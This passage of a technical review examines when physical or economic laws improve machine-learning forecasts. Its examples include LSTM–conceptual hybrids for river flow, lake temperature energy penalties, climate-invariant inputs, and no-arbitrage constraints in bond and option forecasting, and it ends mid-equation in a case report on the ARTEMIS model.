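| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

An LSTM with no conceptual model scored 0.87, so adding plausible physics did not improve the score. The plausible physics also did slightly worse than a single bucket. The NonSense hybrid even beat the stand-alone SHM in 60 percent of the basins. If the researchers had compared only SHM with and without the LSTM, they could have attributed the gain to combining physics and learning, when almost all of it came from the learning.

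The bucket shows how a network can get around a conceptual model. Its outflow is the stored water divided by a parameter k, and the LSTM could set k anywhere between 1 and 500 each day. If the bucket holds 100 mm, the flow can be anything from 0.2 to 100 mm a day. The formula therefore rules out very little except releasing more water than the bucket holds. The learned corrections to wrong equations had the same weakness when they could take any value at any time.

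NonSense is a control for the storages and pathways but not for conservation, because all three conceptual models conserve water. The basins where the models failed provide some evidence about conservation. The pure LSTM scored below zero in 3 basins and the SHM hybrid in 44. Of those 44, 37 were also among the worst basins for SHM alone, which suggests faulty input data. The LSTM can learn to correct for rain missing from the data, but the hybrid has to conserve water, so it cannot release water that was missing from its input.

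The last column of the table tests the models on soil moisture, which was not in their training data. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the water level in each model's soil storage, or in Bucket's only storage, with ERA5-Land, a widely used reconstruction of land conditions. The correlation was 0.86 for SHM but also 0.85 for NonSense, so SHM's result is not good evidence that the built-in physics produced a meaningful latent state. Soil moisture closely follows rain and evaporation, which all the models receive as inputs. An earlier group had obtained 0.90 from a pure LSTM, but only by using soil moisture data to train a separate read-out on its memory cells.

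### Entropy as a sign of compensation

A hybrid model's accuracy does not show whether its network uses the conceptual model or bypasses it. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging this by how much the network has to vary the conceptual model's parameters. If the conceptual model were exactly right, its parameters would be constant and the network would have almost nothing to vary. The more the network has to vary them, the more it is probably compensating for errors in the conceptual model.

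They measure this variation by its entropy,

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

where p(x) describes how often the quantity x takes each value over time. For a quantity spread evenly over a range of width w, the entropy is log w. That is 0 for a width of 1 and −4.6 for a width of 0.01, and it falls without limit as the quantity approaches a constant.

Parameter entropies are hard to compare between models with different numbers of parameters. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measure the entropy of the network's hidden states, the internal values from which it computes its output. Each of their networks for the British rivers has 64 of these, all between −1 and 1. They count the physics added by a conceptual model as helpful if it lowers the entropy relative to a pure LSTM, and as a burden if it raises it.

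The measure worked well on simulated rivers. The true flow came from a single storage with three constant parameters, and every hybrid fitted it almost perfectly, so accuracy could not distinguish them. With the right conceptual model, the network kept the parameters nearly constant at their true values and had the lowest entropy. With the wrong outflow formula or a second storage that did not exist, the parameters varied with the flow and the entropy was higher than the pure LSTM's. When the right model had one unnecessary parameter, the network set it to zero.

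On the real British rivers, the median entropy was −151 for the pure LSTM, −128 for NonSense, −113 for SHM and −111 for Bucket. The pure LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91 percent of the 671 basins, and SHM had the lowest in 8 basins.

In one basin where NonSense had the lowest entropy, daily storage records showed that the network had set the parameters so that water effectively skipped two of the three storages. NonSense therefore behaved much like a single bucket with a delay. In the same basin, the SHM hybrid left its slow storage unused, although its predicted flow looked much like that of ordinary SHM. A hybrid can therefore conserve water exactly and still not use its storages as designed.

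### What the referees objected to

The journal published its referees' reports, which include some strong objections. In *Review for HESS manuscript* (2025), an anonymous referee writes that "entropy measures variability, not correctness". A parameter may need to vary because the data are noisy or because the process it represents itself varies. The results on real rivers support this objection. The measure ranks a deliberately absurd model ahead of a plausible one, and Bucket has the highest entropy of the three hybrids although it predicts best. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues accept that low entropy does not prove a conceptual model realistic, and recommend inspecting the parameters as well.

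The same referee objects that letting every parameter change daily gives the network too much freedom, so it unsurprisingly overrides the physics. The published paper tests this by letting only one of SHM's eight parameters change. Accuracy was then only slightly better than with constant parameters and well below that of the full hybrid. The physics therefore does constrain the network if the modeller restricts it enough, but on these data the restriction made predictions worse. The referee also suggested testing on basins with no flow records, where a tighter constraint might help, but Álvarez Chaves and colleagues did not do so.

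Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang, the other referees in the published review of *When physics gets in the way*, question the choice of baseline, because modellers usually add a network to improve a conceptual model. By that standard the SHM hybrid succeeded, raising efficiency from 0.76 to 0.84. The referees also say that many hydrologists want physical structure because it gives interpretable estimates of evaporation or soil moisture, even if it does not improve flow predictions. That is a fair point, but the soil moisture results weaken it, because NonSense produced nearly the same estimates. They also ask whether the entropy results would hold for networks of other sizes.

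The anonymous referee's last argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a conceptual model builds in cause and effect, such as more evaporation at higher temperatures, and so its projections for a warmer climate could be more reliable. A test on the same rivers in the following decade provides little evidence about that.

### Hybrids on the largest floods

A year after the placebo experiment, some of the same researchers found a case where built-in physics does help. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) trained models on 531 US basins using only years without a flood above the five-year level, much as Frame and colleagues had done. Their hybrid used an LSTM to set the parameters of 16 parallel copies of HBV, a standard conceptual model. Only 2 of the 13 parameters in each copy could vary over time, so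 the physics constrained this network more tightly than SHM had the earlier one.

Across all test years, the median efficiency was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. The LSTM led the hybrid by 0.04, the same amount by which exact conservation lowered efficiency in flood years in the earlier study. The researchers also scored 17,580 flood peaks separately. The LSTM was slightly more accurate for floods up to the 25-year level. For larger floods, the LSTM and the hybrid differed by less than repeated training runs of the same model did. For the most extreme peaks, the hybrid's errors were slightly lower. All the models predicted these peaks poorly, with typical errors close to 60 percent for floods above the 50-year level.

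The hybrid has an advantage because an LSTM's output is usually a weighted sum of hidden states between −1 and 1, so it cannot exceed a ceiling set by the weights. In one trained network the ceiling was 83.9 mm of flow a day and the largest prediction was 78.9 mm, but a few of the real floods exceeded 200 mm. HBV's storages have no upper limit, and any rain that does not evaporate must eventually flow out.

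This is an out-of-distribution benefit of built-in structure that a loss penalty would not have provided, because the penalised network would have the same ceiling. But the benefit is not specific to physics, because a different output layer could remove the ceiling without any physical law. Training on all available years, as a flood forecaster would, also raises the ceiling.

In two of the largest floods in the same study, both in Oregon, more water flowed down the river than was recorded as rain. The rainfall data may have missed some rain. Melting snow could also explain the difference, but Acuña Espinoza and colleagues cite earlier research in which basin-wide rainfall estimates were more biased during extreme events. If that is generally true, the measurements fit the conservation law least well in the storms where it would be most useful. This could explain why enforcing exact conservation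 hurt performance in flood years but not in ordinary ones, although nobody in these studies tested that directly.

### An energy penalty for lakes

The river studies have plenty of data and use hard constraints. Lake temperature is a more favourable case, because many lakes have only occasional readings and the physics is a penalty in the loss.

The law is conservation of energy. Over a day, the change in a lake's heat content should equal the heat that enters through the surface, mainly as sunlight and infrared radiation, minus the heat that leaves. A program can calculate both sides from the weather and the network's predicted temperatures, so it can compute the residual on every day with weather data, including the many days when nobody measured the lake. Those days act as collocation points.

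Jia, Willard and colleagues, who developed this penalty, made it ignore small imbalances because measurements are imperfect. With a tolerance of 10 watts per square metre, for example, an imbalance of 8 adds no penalty and one of 50 is penalised as 40. The tolerance covers errors in the weather data and minor heat flows that the equation leaves out. An exact constraint would force the model to adjust its predicted temperatures to compensate for them.

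In *Process-Guided Deep Learning Predictions of Lake Water Temperature* (2019), Read, Jia and colleagues tested the method on 68 lakes. The median error was 1.65 °C, compared with 1.78 °C for a network without physics and 2.03 °C for a conventional lake model. The energy penalty can't account for all of this gain, because the researchers had also pre-trained the network on temperatures simulated by the conventional model. On two lakes studied in detail, the method was the most accurate only when the simulated temperatures were more varied than the real training data. This suggests the benefit came at least partly from pre-training on a wider range of conditions, as it did in the synthetic tests outside the training range.

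### Conservation in a warmer climate

Climate modellers face a more extreme version of the same problem, because they must predict conditions that nobody has measured. Their models divide the atmosphere into cells too large to contain individual clouds, so some researchers train neural networks on finer simulations to estimate the clouds' effects. *CERA* (2025) notes that networks trained on the present climate often do poorly in a warmer one.

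In 2021 Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues compared two ways to make a neural network conserve energy and mass, a penalty in the loss and a constraint built into the architecture. The built-in constraint conserved both to within rounding error without making the network less accurate. But in a 2020 conference paper, Beucler and colleagues had concluded that neither kind of constraint was enough to guarantee good predictions in unseen climates.

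For example, suppose a network predicts how much clouds heat two layers of air, and conservation fixes the total at 10 units. In the warmer climate the true values are 2 and 8, but the network predicts 7 and 3. The prediction conserves energy but is wrong by 5 units in each layer. With 30 layers, a law that fixes the total would leave 29 independent ways to be wrong. These are the invisible directions of the theoretical results, and only data or other knowledge can determine the values along them.

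*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) applies another kind of physical knowledge to the inputs and leaves the loss unchanged. Air can hold roughly 7 percent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so tropical air at 80 percent relative humidity might contain 18 grams of vapour per kilogram today and about 24 grams after 4 degrees of warming. If the network's input is grams of vapour, the second value may lie outside the range of its training data. Using relative humidity instead keeps the input within that range, because it is 80 percent in both cases.

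The researchers rescaled three inputs in this way. They replaced humidity with relative humidity, replaced temperature with a measure of how buoyant a rising plume of air would be, and rescaled the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface. In simulations of an ocean-covered planet, the mean squared error of the network with raw inputs rose about tenfold when they applied it to the warm tropics. With all three inputs rescaled, the error came within about 25 percent of that of a network trained on the warm climate.

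Rescaling probably succeeded where conservation did not because the network's inputs had shifted outside the range of its training data, and conservation only restricts how the outputs add up. But rescaling assumes that clouds respond to relative humidity and buoyancy in the same way in both climates. If they didn't, the network would make wrong predictions without indicating any uncertainty.

*CERA* tries to learn a suitable transformation from data. It trains a latent state on inputs from the present climate and one that is 4 degrees warmer, but with correct outputs only for the present one. The loss penalises differences between the distributions of the latent states in the two climates. Like many physics-informed losses, it penalises a latent state, but it contains no physical law. The method resembles Poseidon's hybrid training, which also used unlabelled inputs from the test conditions.

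### A faulty law or a faulty instrument

Suppose a hydrologist has only the records from the first example, with 900 mm of rain, 400 mm of river flow and an estimated 600 mm of evaporation. The flow and evaporation add up to 100 mm more than the rain. The rain gauges may have missed 100 mm, evaporation may have been only 500 mm, the river gauge may read too high, or water may have seeped in underground from a neighbouring basin. In the last case, the law is false for the basin as the modeller has drawn it, even though water is conserved. All four explanations fit the records equally well, as would a model based on any of them.

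Additional measurements can narrow this down. Frame and colleagues could tell that at least one of their rainfall datasets was biased because the two gave different totals for the same basins. An independent measurement of evaporation would narrow it down further. Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues could see their consistency barrier only because they knew the exact solution. Without such evidence, a field comparison measures how well a model predicts the next reading, including any measurement error, as with the coffee thermometer that read too high.

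How much exact conservation matters depends on how the model is used. A flood forecaster who issues warnings when a gauge passes a certain level needs to predict that gauge's readings. A climate modeller has no future readings to compare with, and may need exact conservation because, as Frame and colleagues point out, small unexplained losses of water would add up in a long global simulation. A model that lost 1 percent of its water each year would have 37 percent left after a century, however accurate its daily predictions were at the start.

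## Economic laws as constraints: evidence from forecasting

The best-known law in finance is no-arbitrage, the absence of riskless profits at no cost. It concerns how the prices of different assets fit together on the same day, whereas forecasters usually want to know how those prices will change. Conservation of water, by contrast, concerns the water that a hydrologist wants to predict. No-arbitrage holds closely in large markets, because traders who find a riskless profit repeat the trade until prices move and the profit disappears, but it restricts forecasts much less than one might expect.

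### Real-world and risk-neutral probabilities

Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 90 in a year. Anyone can borrow or lend at a riskless rate of 2 percent. If the probability of a rise is 0.6, the expected price is 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 90 = 108, a return of 8 percent. The 6 points above the riskless rate are a risk premium, which investors earn for bearing the risk of a loss.

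An option on this share gives its holder the right to buy it for 105 in a year. The option will be worth 15 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. A trader can get the same payoffs by buying half a share for 50 and borrowing 44.12 of that sum. After a year, the half share will be worth 60 or 45 and the debt will be 45, which leaves 15 or 0. This copy costs 50 − 44.12 = 5.88, so the option must also cost 5.88. If it cost more, the trader could sell the option, buy the copy and keep the difference without risk.

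This calculation did not use the probability of a rise. A shorter way to get the same price is to find the probability q at which the share would earn only the riskless 2 percent on average. Solving 120q + 90(1 − q) = 102 gives q = 0.4. The option's expected payoff is then 0.4 × 15 = 6, and discounting it by a year's interest gives 6/1.02 = 5.88.

Probabilities like q are called risk-neutral, because they would produce today's prices if investors did not mind risk. Economists label them Q and the real-world probabilities P. The general rule, as Rodriguez Manzi (2026), in *Volatility Surface Reconstruction Using Deep Learning Under No-Arbitrage Constraints*, writes it, is

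price today = e^(−rτ) × E_Q[payoff]

where r is the riskless rate, τ the time until the payoff and E_Q an average that uses the risk-neutral probabilities. The real-world probabilities can vary widely without changing any price:

| Real-world probability of a rise | Expected return on the share | Price of the option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 5.88 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 5.88 |
| 0.8 | 14% | 5.88 |

A model could price both assets perfectly and still forecast any return between −10 and 20 percent.

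Prices carry some information about the future. In models where prices move continuously, switching from P to Q changes the drift but not the diffusion, so option prices can reveal a share's current volatility, but they are a less reliable guide to its future volatility. If volatility itself varies randomly, its drift can differ between P and Q, and the volatility that option prices imply for the next month can be higher on average than the volatility that follows.

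### Which drift belongs in the pricing equation

To use no-arbitrage as a physics-informed loss, a modeller needs it in the form of a differential equation. The Feynman–Kac theorem supplies one. Suppose S follows the stochastic differential equation dS = a dt + b dW, where a is the drift, b the diffusion and W a continuous random walk. Let V(S, t) be the expected payoff at a later date T, discounted at the rate r, when the process is at S at time t. Then V satisfies

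∂V/∂t + a ∂V/∂S + ½b² ∂²V/∂S² − rV = 0

and equals the payoff at T. The left-hand side is a residual that a program can compute at any collocation point.

The theorem holds for any drift, as long as the expectation uses the same drift. But V is a market price only if a is the risk-neutral drift, which is rS for a share that pays no dividends. For example, the price of the share itself is V = S, so ∂V/∂S is 1, the other two derivatives are zero and the residual is a − rS. At a share price of 100, the risk-neutral drift of 2 per year gives a residual of 2 − 2 = 0. The real-world drift of 8 per year gives a residual of 8 − 2 = 6, so a loss that used it would penalise the correct price.

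The opposite mistake is to fit a latent process to the pricing equation, which uses the risk-neutral drift, and then use that process to forecast. In the example, such a model would forecast a return of 2 percent instead of 8. The distinction matters for ARTEMIS, the model in the later case report, because it uses penalties derived from prices.

### When no-arbitrage leaves bond forecasts unchanged

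Economists have tested no-arbitrage as a forecasting aid most thoroughly on government bonds. A bond's yield is the average annual return from holding it until it matures, and the yield curve shows the yields for different maturities. If the one-year yield is 2 percent and the two-year yield is 2.5 percent, then, ignoring compounding, the risk-neutral expectation of next year's one-year yield is 3 percent, because 2 and 3 average 2.5. The real-world expectation might be 2.2 percent, with a risk premium accounting for the 0.8-point difference.

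Joslin, Singleton and Zhu proved in *A New Perspective on Gaussian Dynamic Term Structure Models* (2011) that no-arbitrage has no effect on certain forecasts in a widely used class of models. Yields of different maturities move closely together, so these models use three combinations of yields, roughly the level, slope and curvature of the curve, to capture most of the movement. These factors follow a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each factor from last month's values of all three. A second VAR, with the same random fluctuations but a different drift, describes the factors' risk-neutral behaviour and determines the yield at every maturity.

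Fitting such a model means maximising the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the observed data. For each month, the likelihood is a product of two parts:

f(yields now | factors now) × f(factors now | factors last month)

No-arbitrage applies to the part on the left, which contains the risk-neutral drift. The forecast depends on the real-world drift, which is in the part on the right. The two parts share only the covariance of the random fluctuations, and this does not affect the forecast because, as Arnold Zellner showed in 1962, an ordinary regression of the factors on last month's factors maximises the right-hand part whatever the covariance is. A forecaster who imposes no-arbitrage therefore gets exactly the same factor forecasts as one who ignores it.

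The proof requires three conditions besides normally distributed fluctuations of constant size:

- The factors are combinations of yields that the model prices without error.
- Nothing restricts the real-world drift of the factors.
- Nothing links the real-world drift to the risk-neutral one.

Under these conditions, even additional restrictions on the risk-neutral drift do not change the forecasts. Christensen, Diebold and Rudebusch reported better forecasts from a popular no-arbitrage model of this kind and credited its pricing structure. Joslin and colleagues attribute the improvement to restrictions that the model also placed on the real-world drift.

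They checked the theory on US Treasury yields from 1990 to 2007, refitting each model every month on all the data up to that point. The table gives the percentage change in typical forecast error twelve months ahead, relative to an unrestricted VAR, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Restrictions | First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-arbitrage only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
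| Each factor depends only on its own past | −21.6 | 5.7 | −13.0 |
| The same, with no-arbitrage | −21.6 | 5.6 | −13.0 |
| Factors share one random-walk trend | −13.5 | −6.2 | −0.7 |
| The same, with no-arbitrage | −13.6 | −6.0 | −0.9 |
| No-arbitrage, with risk premiums limited | −7.1 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| No-arbitrage, with errors in every yield | 12.9 | −10.0 | 10.6 |

Restricting the real-world drift made a large difference to the forecasts, but adding no-arbitrage made almost none. The drift restriction, under which each factor depends only on its own past, is rejected at the 1 percent level, with a test statistic of 44 against a critical value of 16.8. It still reduced the error in the first factor by more than a fifth, probably because it left three slopes to estimate instead of nine. The false law in the tank example helped with few readings for the same reason. The exact percentages are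 uncertain because the forecasts span only about 13 years and the twelve-month periods overlap.

For the next-to-last row, Joslin and colleagues assumed that all changes in risk premiums depend on a single combination of the factors. A risk premium is the gap between the two drifts, so this assumption links one drift to the other. Every month supplies a whole curve of prices, so the data determine the risk-neutral drift precisely, and the assumption lets some of that precision improve the forecast. Statistical tests did not reject the assumption.

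The last row drops the condition that the model prices the factors exactly. The forecasts then do change, some for better and some for worse, but the method of estimating the factors changes too, so no-arbitrage may not be the cause. In *Why Gaussian macro-finance term structure models are (nearly) unconstrained factor-VARs*, Joslin, Le and Singleton (2013) studied models that include macroeconomic variables and allow a pricing error in every yield, and found that the restrictions still made little difference.

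### Gains that come from something else

The theorem concerns only the factors, but Duffee (2011), in *Forecasting with the term structure*, concluded that no-arbitrage does not improve forecasts of individual yields either, because the relations among yields are easy to estimate precisely without it. In terms of the tank example, the law acts along a direction that has almost no noise to remove.

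Restrictions on how yields change over time helped Duffee's forecasts, but he could impose them without assuming no-arbitrage. The most useful restriction was that the first factor follows a random walk, so the best forecast of its future value is its present value. A simple model built on this assumption forecast more accurately than various alternatives.

Carriero and Giacomini (2011) measured the usefulness of no-arbitrage restrictions according to what the forecaster cares about. By a statistical measure of accuracy, the restrictions helped by reducing the uncertainty of the estimated parameters, but theory-free restrictions that also reduced this uncertainty helped more. This comparison is a placebo test much like the nonsensical river model, and it showed no advantage from the law's economic content. By an economic measure, the theory-free restrictions no longer did better, provided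 the no-arbitrage model allowed the risk premium to vary over time. The no-arbitrage restrictions also became less useful over the period studied.

Favero, Niu and Sala (2009), however, found in *Term Structure Forecasting* that no-arbitrage helped forecast US yields, especially over shorter horizons, as did extracting the factors from a larger set of data. Such disagreements may stem from the choice of baseline. A VAR that predicts seven yields from one another has 56 drift parameters, while a VAR of three factors has 12, so a three-factor no-arbitrage model can beat the larger VAR simply because it has fewer parameters. Joslin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a no-arbitrage model with one that has the same factors but permits arbitrage.

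### Theory as an adjustable prior

Macroeconomists have long had a method for choosing how much weight to give a doubtful theory. Their standard theories, dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, derive the behaviour of output, inflation and interest rates from assumptions about how households, firms and the central bank plan ahead. Few economists think these assumptions are literally true. In 2004, Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide proposed using a DSGE model as a prior for a vector autoregression (VAR), which amounts to a soft constraint.

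The method, called DSGE-VAR, in effect adds artificial data from the theory to the real data. With T real quarters, it adds λT artificial ones and fits the VAR to both. Suppose the theory implies that 0.9 of this quarter's inflation carries over to the next, and the data alone suggest 0.5. If both sets of data vary equally, the estimate is

(0.5 + 0.9λ)/(1 + λ)

which is 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.7 at λ = 1 and close to 0.9 when λ is very large. The penalised river flow followed the same formula.

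Del Negro and Schorfheide choose the λ that gives the real data the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability density the model assigns to the data, averaged over the possible parameter values. It equals the product of the densities the model assigns to each quarter's actual outcome when predicting it from earlier quarters. This method therefore gives less weight to a theory that predicts badly or a VAR so flexible that it spreads its predictions too widely.

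With a small model of the US economy, the best λ was about 0.6, or 60 artificial quarters for every 100 real ones. The resulting forecasts were more accurate than an unrestricted VAR's and competitive with those from a standard statistical prior that pulls each variable towards a random walk. In 2007, Del Negro and Schorfheide repeated the exercise with Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters on a much larger DSGE model, and the best λ was about 1. They concluded that the theory was good enough to use but its errors were too large to ignore.

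These values show that the data favour some pull towards the theory, but the economics in it may not be the reason. Any sensible prior stabilises the estimates of a VAR with many parameters, and the random-walk prior did so with hardly any economics. With a fixed λ, the theory's influence also does not fade as data accumulate, because the artificial sample grows with the real one. If the theory is wrong, the error it introduces therefore remains, as it does in the kernel theorems when the penalty weight stays fixed. Re-estimating λ as the sample grows should reduce this error.

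Pirmin Fessler and Maximilian Kasy apply the same idea to estimates of wages, labour demand and consumer demand. They shrink their estimates towards a theory's predictions, by an amount that depends on how well the theory fits the data. With hundreds of pairs of tanks, for example, the engineer could estimate the best penalty weight from the data. Suppose the measured values of the difference d have a mean square of 5, of which noise accounts for 1. The true differences then have a mean square of about 4, so the best estimate keeps 4/5 of each measured difference. This corresponds to the penalty weight of 1/8 that was best for d = 2.

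Bond forecasters have used no-arbitrage in the same flexible way. Carriero (2007), in *Forecasting the Yield Curve Using Priors from No Arbitrage Affine Term Structure*, used it as a prior for a VAR of five US yields, to allow for errors in the theory, and found that this could make forecasts substantially more accurate. *No-Arbitrage Priors, Drifting Volatilities, and the Term Structure of Interest Rates* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2020) extended the method by letting the size of the random fluctuations change over time. The extended model forecast better than both a random walk and a model that imposed the theory exactly.

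However, Carriero and colleagues traced little of this gain to the no-arbitrage restrictions on how yields depend on the factors. They suggest that the prior worked better than the exact model because it also relaxed the assumptions that a few factors explain all yields and that only the factors' latest values matter. Much of the benefit of softening the constraint may therefore have come from weakening assumptions that no-arbitrage does not require.

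### No-arbitrage on option prices

No-arbitrage helps more when the task is to fill in missing prices. Dealers quote options for many strikes (the prices at which the holder may buy or sell) and many maturities, but some combinations rarely trade. They express each option's price as an implied volatility, the volatility that would produce that price in the Black–Scholes formula. The implied volatilities for all strikes and maturities form a surface, and dealers need the whole surface to price other contracts.

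Rodriguez Manzi trained six kinds of neural network, each with about 288,000 parameters, to complete surfaces on a grid of 8 maturities and 25 strikes when 30 percent of the points were missing. The loss penalised surfaces that appeared to permit a "butterfly" trade, in which a trader buys options at two strikes and sells two at a strike between them. The penalty applied wherever the total variance (the squared implied volatility multiplied by the time to maturity) curved downwards when plotted against the logarithm of the strike.

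Most of the training used 10,000 synthetic surfaces from the Heston model, in which volatility varies randomly. Rodriguez Manzi then adapted three of the networks to real options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The table gives typical errors at the missing points, in percentage points of volatility, with and without a penalty of weight 0.1.

| Network | Synthetic, no penalty | Synthetic, penalty | Real, no penalty | Real, penalty |
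|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net (convolutions at several scales) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Convolutional network | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Transformer | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Fully connected network | 0.57 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Fully connected autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.69 | – | – |

On synthetic surfaces, the penalty's effect depended on the architecture. Convolutional networks may learn a rule about curvature more easily than fully connected networks because convolutions combine neighbouring grid points, while a fully connected network has no built-in information about which points are neighbours. Rodriguez Manzi describes the penalty as free regularisation for the convolutional networks.

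The synthetic results in the table come from single training runs. A sweep over six penalty weights, averaging three runs each, supports a more modest conclusion. The U-Net's apparent gain disappeared, with its error staying at 0.44 for weights up to 0.1 and rising to 0.47 at a weight of 1. The convolutional network's error fell from 0.50 to 0.47 at a weight of 0.05. The transformer's error was lowest at a weight of 0.01, at 0.42, and rose to 0.56 at a weight of 1, although its training had not converged at that weight. Larger weights steadily reduced violations in all three models, from 46 to 14 percent of grid points for the transformer.

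On real surfaces, the penalty also reduced violations but raised the error of all three networks by 24 to 37 percent. Rodriguez Manzi attributes the higher error to real surfaces being noisier and curving downwards in places, for example around company earnings announcements. This resembles the river basin case, where the law was true but the measurements did not obey it.

But the law in this loss is also slightly false, because it penalises total variance, w, for not being convex (for curving downwards), whereas no-arbitrage only requires the option's price to be a convex function of the strike. Where w is level, for instance, no-arbitrage allows its second derivative to be as low as −2, but the penalty begins at 0. The synthetic surfaces came from a model without arbitrage, yet they broke the penalised rule at 8.6 percent of points. Rodriguez Manzi attributes this to the coarse grid, but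 a convex curve passes the test on any grid, so the true curves were probably not convex everywhere. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm on real data came from noisy quotes and how much from an overly strict rule.

Other researchers build the exact inequalities into the training of volatility models. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (Hoshisashi, Phelan and Barucca, 2026) adds a penalty that is zero while an inequality holds and grows once the model breaks it. The paper adjusts the weights automatically and reports fewer violations than with standard physics-informed networks. *ARBITER* (Zhang, 2025) builds convexity into the architecture and reports high scores on synthetic markets, but several of those scores measure how well the model obeys the law, so any method that enforces a constraint should do well on them, whether or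 not its prices are accurate.

### Laws about the forecast itself

Luyang Chen, Markus Pelger and Jason Zhu used no-arbitrage to predict which shares earn high returns for their risk, which seems to contradict the bond results. The difference lies in how they write the law. Instead of changing the probabilities, they keep the real-world ones and give each outcome a weight M, called the stochastic discount factor. No-arbitrage then requires that

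E_P[M × (return on an asset − riskless return)] = 0

for every asset. In the share example, M is 0.654 if the share rises and 1.471 if it falls. The return above the riskless rate is 18 percent or −12 percent, so the average is 0.6 × 0.654 × 18 − 0.4 × 1.471 × 12, which is zero to within rounding. The larger weight on the bad outcome represents investors' dislike of losses.

This version uses real-world probabilities and actual returns, so fitting it requires data on the risk premium that the pricing equation leaves out. Chen, Pelger and Zhu trained one network to construct M from company and economic data, and a second to find the portfolios on which M performed worst. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. On later data, their method achieved an annual ratio of 2.6, compared with 1.5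 for a network that forecast returns directly.

The law may not explain the whole difference. In theory, M determines the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio, so their network learned something very close to what the test measured. The forecasting network instead minimised its squared error on individual returns, which are mostly unpredictable noise. A network trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio without the no-arbitrage condition would be a closer comparison.

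Weaker laws can also be useful if they concern the forecast directly. In *Physics-informed machine learning*, a doctoral thesis written with the French electricity company EDF, Doumèche (2025) develops a framework for constraining forecasts of electricity demand and tourism. One of the thesis's examples of economic knowledge is that demand falls when the price rises, other things being equal. That qualification matters because a cold evening raises both demand and price, so the two may well rise together in the raw data. A constraint that demand falls as price rises would be false of that overall relation but could be true of how the forecast responds to price at a given temperature.

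Tourism figures follow an even simpler law, that the numbers for a country's regions add up to the national total. Suppose separate models forecast 60 visitors for one region, 50 for another and 100 for the whole country. The closest figures that add up are about 56.7, 46.7 and 103.3. If the three original errors are independent and equally large on average, this adjustment reduces the mean squared error of each forecast by a third. The adjustment helps because the law is exact, the measurements satisfy it and it applies directly to the numbers the forecaster wants.

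Isaiah Andrews and colleagues studied whether economic models carry over to new conditions better than general machine-learning methods do. Both were used to predict the guaranteed sum a person would accept in place of a lottery ticket. The machine-learning methods were more accurate when training and test data came from the same domain, such as one group of people answering one set of questions, but the economic models were more reliable when the test data came from a new domain.

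This is some of the best evidence that economic structure helps out of distribution. The structure was a formula with a few parameters, not a penalty in a loss, and it described the choice the researchers were predicting. The formula's simplicity may also have helped, because a simple formula has less freedom to fit the peculiarities of one domain. Separating the benefit of the theory from the benefit of simplicity would require a comparison with an equally simple formula that has no economic meaning.

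### Predicting what the law governs, or something related

No-arbitrage allows an unusually direct comparison because it applies to two prediction tasks in bond markets. The model of Joslin and colleagues determines the yield at every maturity from three factors, the covariance of their fluctuations and only four other numbers. Without no-arbitrage, a forecaster with seven yields would need 16 numbers to relate the other four yields to the factors, and would still have no estimate for a maturity that never trades. The law can therefore fill in a missing yield today, but under the conditions of the theorem it adds nothing to the forecast of next year's factors.

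The favourable cases mostly follow this pattern. The DSGE prior describes how output and inflation change over time, which is what the forecasters were predicting. The condition that Chen, Pelger and Zhu imposed concerns real-world returns, the tourism constraint concerns the forecasts themselves, and the economic models of lotteries concern the choices people make. But these studies differ in their data, baselines and measures of success, and only the bond theorem isolates the relation between law and target.

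A law can also fail to help when it governs the target quantity. The volatility penalty applied to exactly the quantities that the networks had to reconstruct, but it increased their error on real data. Duffee's explanation for bonds is that a correct law is redundant if the data already determine what it restricts. A law does not strictly have to govern the target to help, either.

Limiting the risk premium improved the bond forecasts because it connected the prices the law governs to the changes the forecaster wanted to predict. But prices alone cannot show whether such a connection is right. In the share example, adding the true risk premium of 6 points to the risk-neutral return of 2 percent gives the correct forecast of 8 percent. A forecaster who believes the premium is 3 points will forecast 5 percent, yet their model will fit the prices of the share and the option just as well.

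## A case report: price-derived penalties and the prediction of volatility

ARTEMIS, a forecasting model for financial markets, applies penalties derived from asset prices to its latent state. Ray (2026) reports in *ARTEMIS* that the model forecast volatility badly and suggests that the penalties may be partly to blame because they concern prices. This is plausible because no-arbitrage sets a share's risk-neutral drift to the riskless rate but does not constrain its diffusion, so shares with volatilities of 10 percent and 40 percent can both satisfy this condition exactly. However, Ray did not test the suggestion, and problems with the data, the penalties and the published figures make other explanations at least as likely.

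### The model and its penalties

ARTEMIS predicts a single number from a window of recent data. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. An encoder turns the window into a series of latent states at evenly spaced times.
2. Starting from the first of these states, the program simulates the stochastic differential equation dz = μ dt + σ dW in small random steps. Neural networks supply the drift μ and the diffusion σ.
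3. A weighted sum of the numbers in the final state gives the prediction.
4. The program calculates four losses, and the optimiser adjusts all the networks to reduce their weighted sum.

The four losses are the forecast error, the two price-derived penalties, and a consistency loss that penalises differences between the simulated states and the encoder's states.

The Feynman–Kac penalty uses an additional network, V(z, t), which represents the price of some unspecified asset. Its residual is

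∂V/∂t + μ · ∇V + ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²V)

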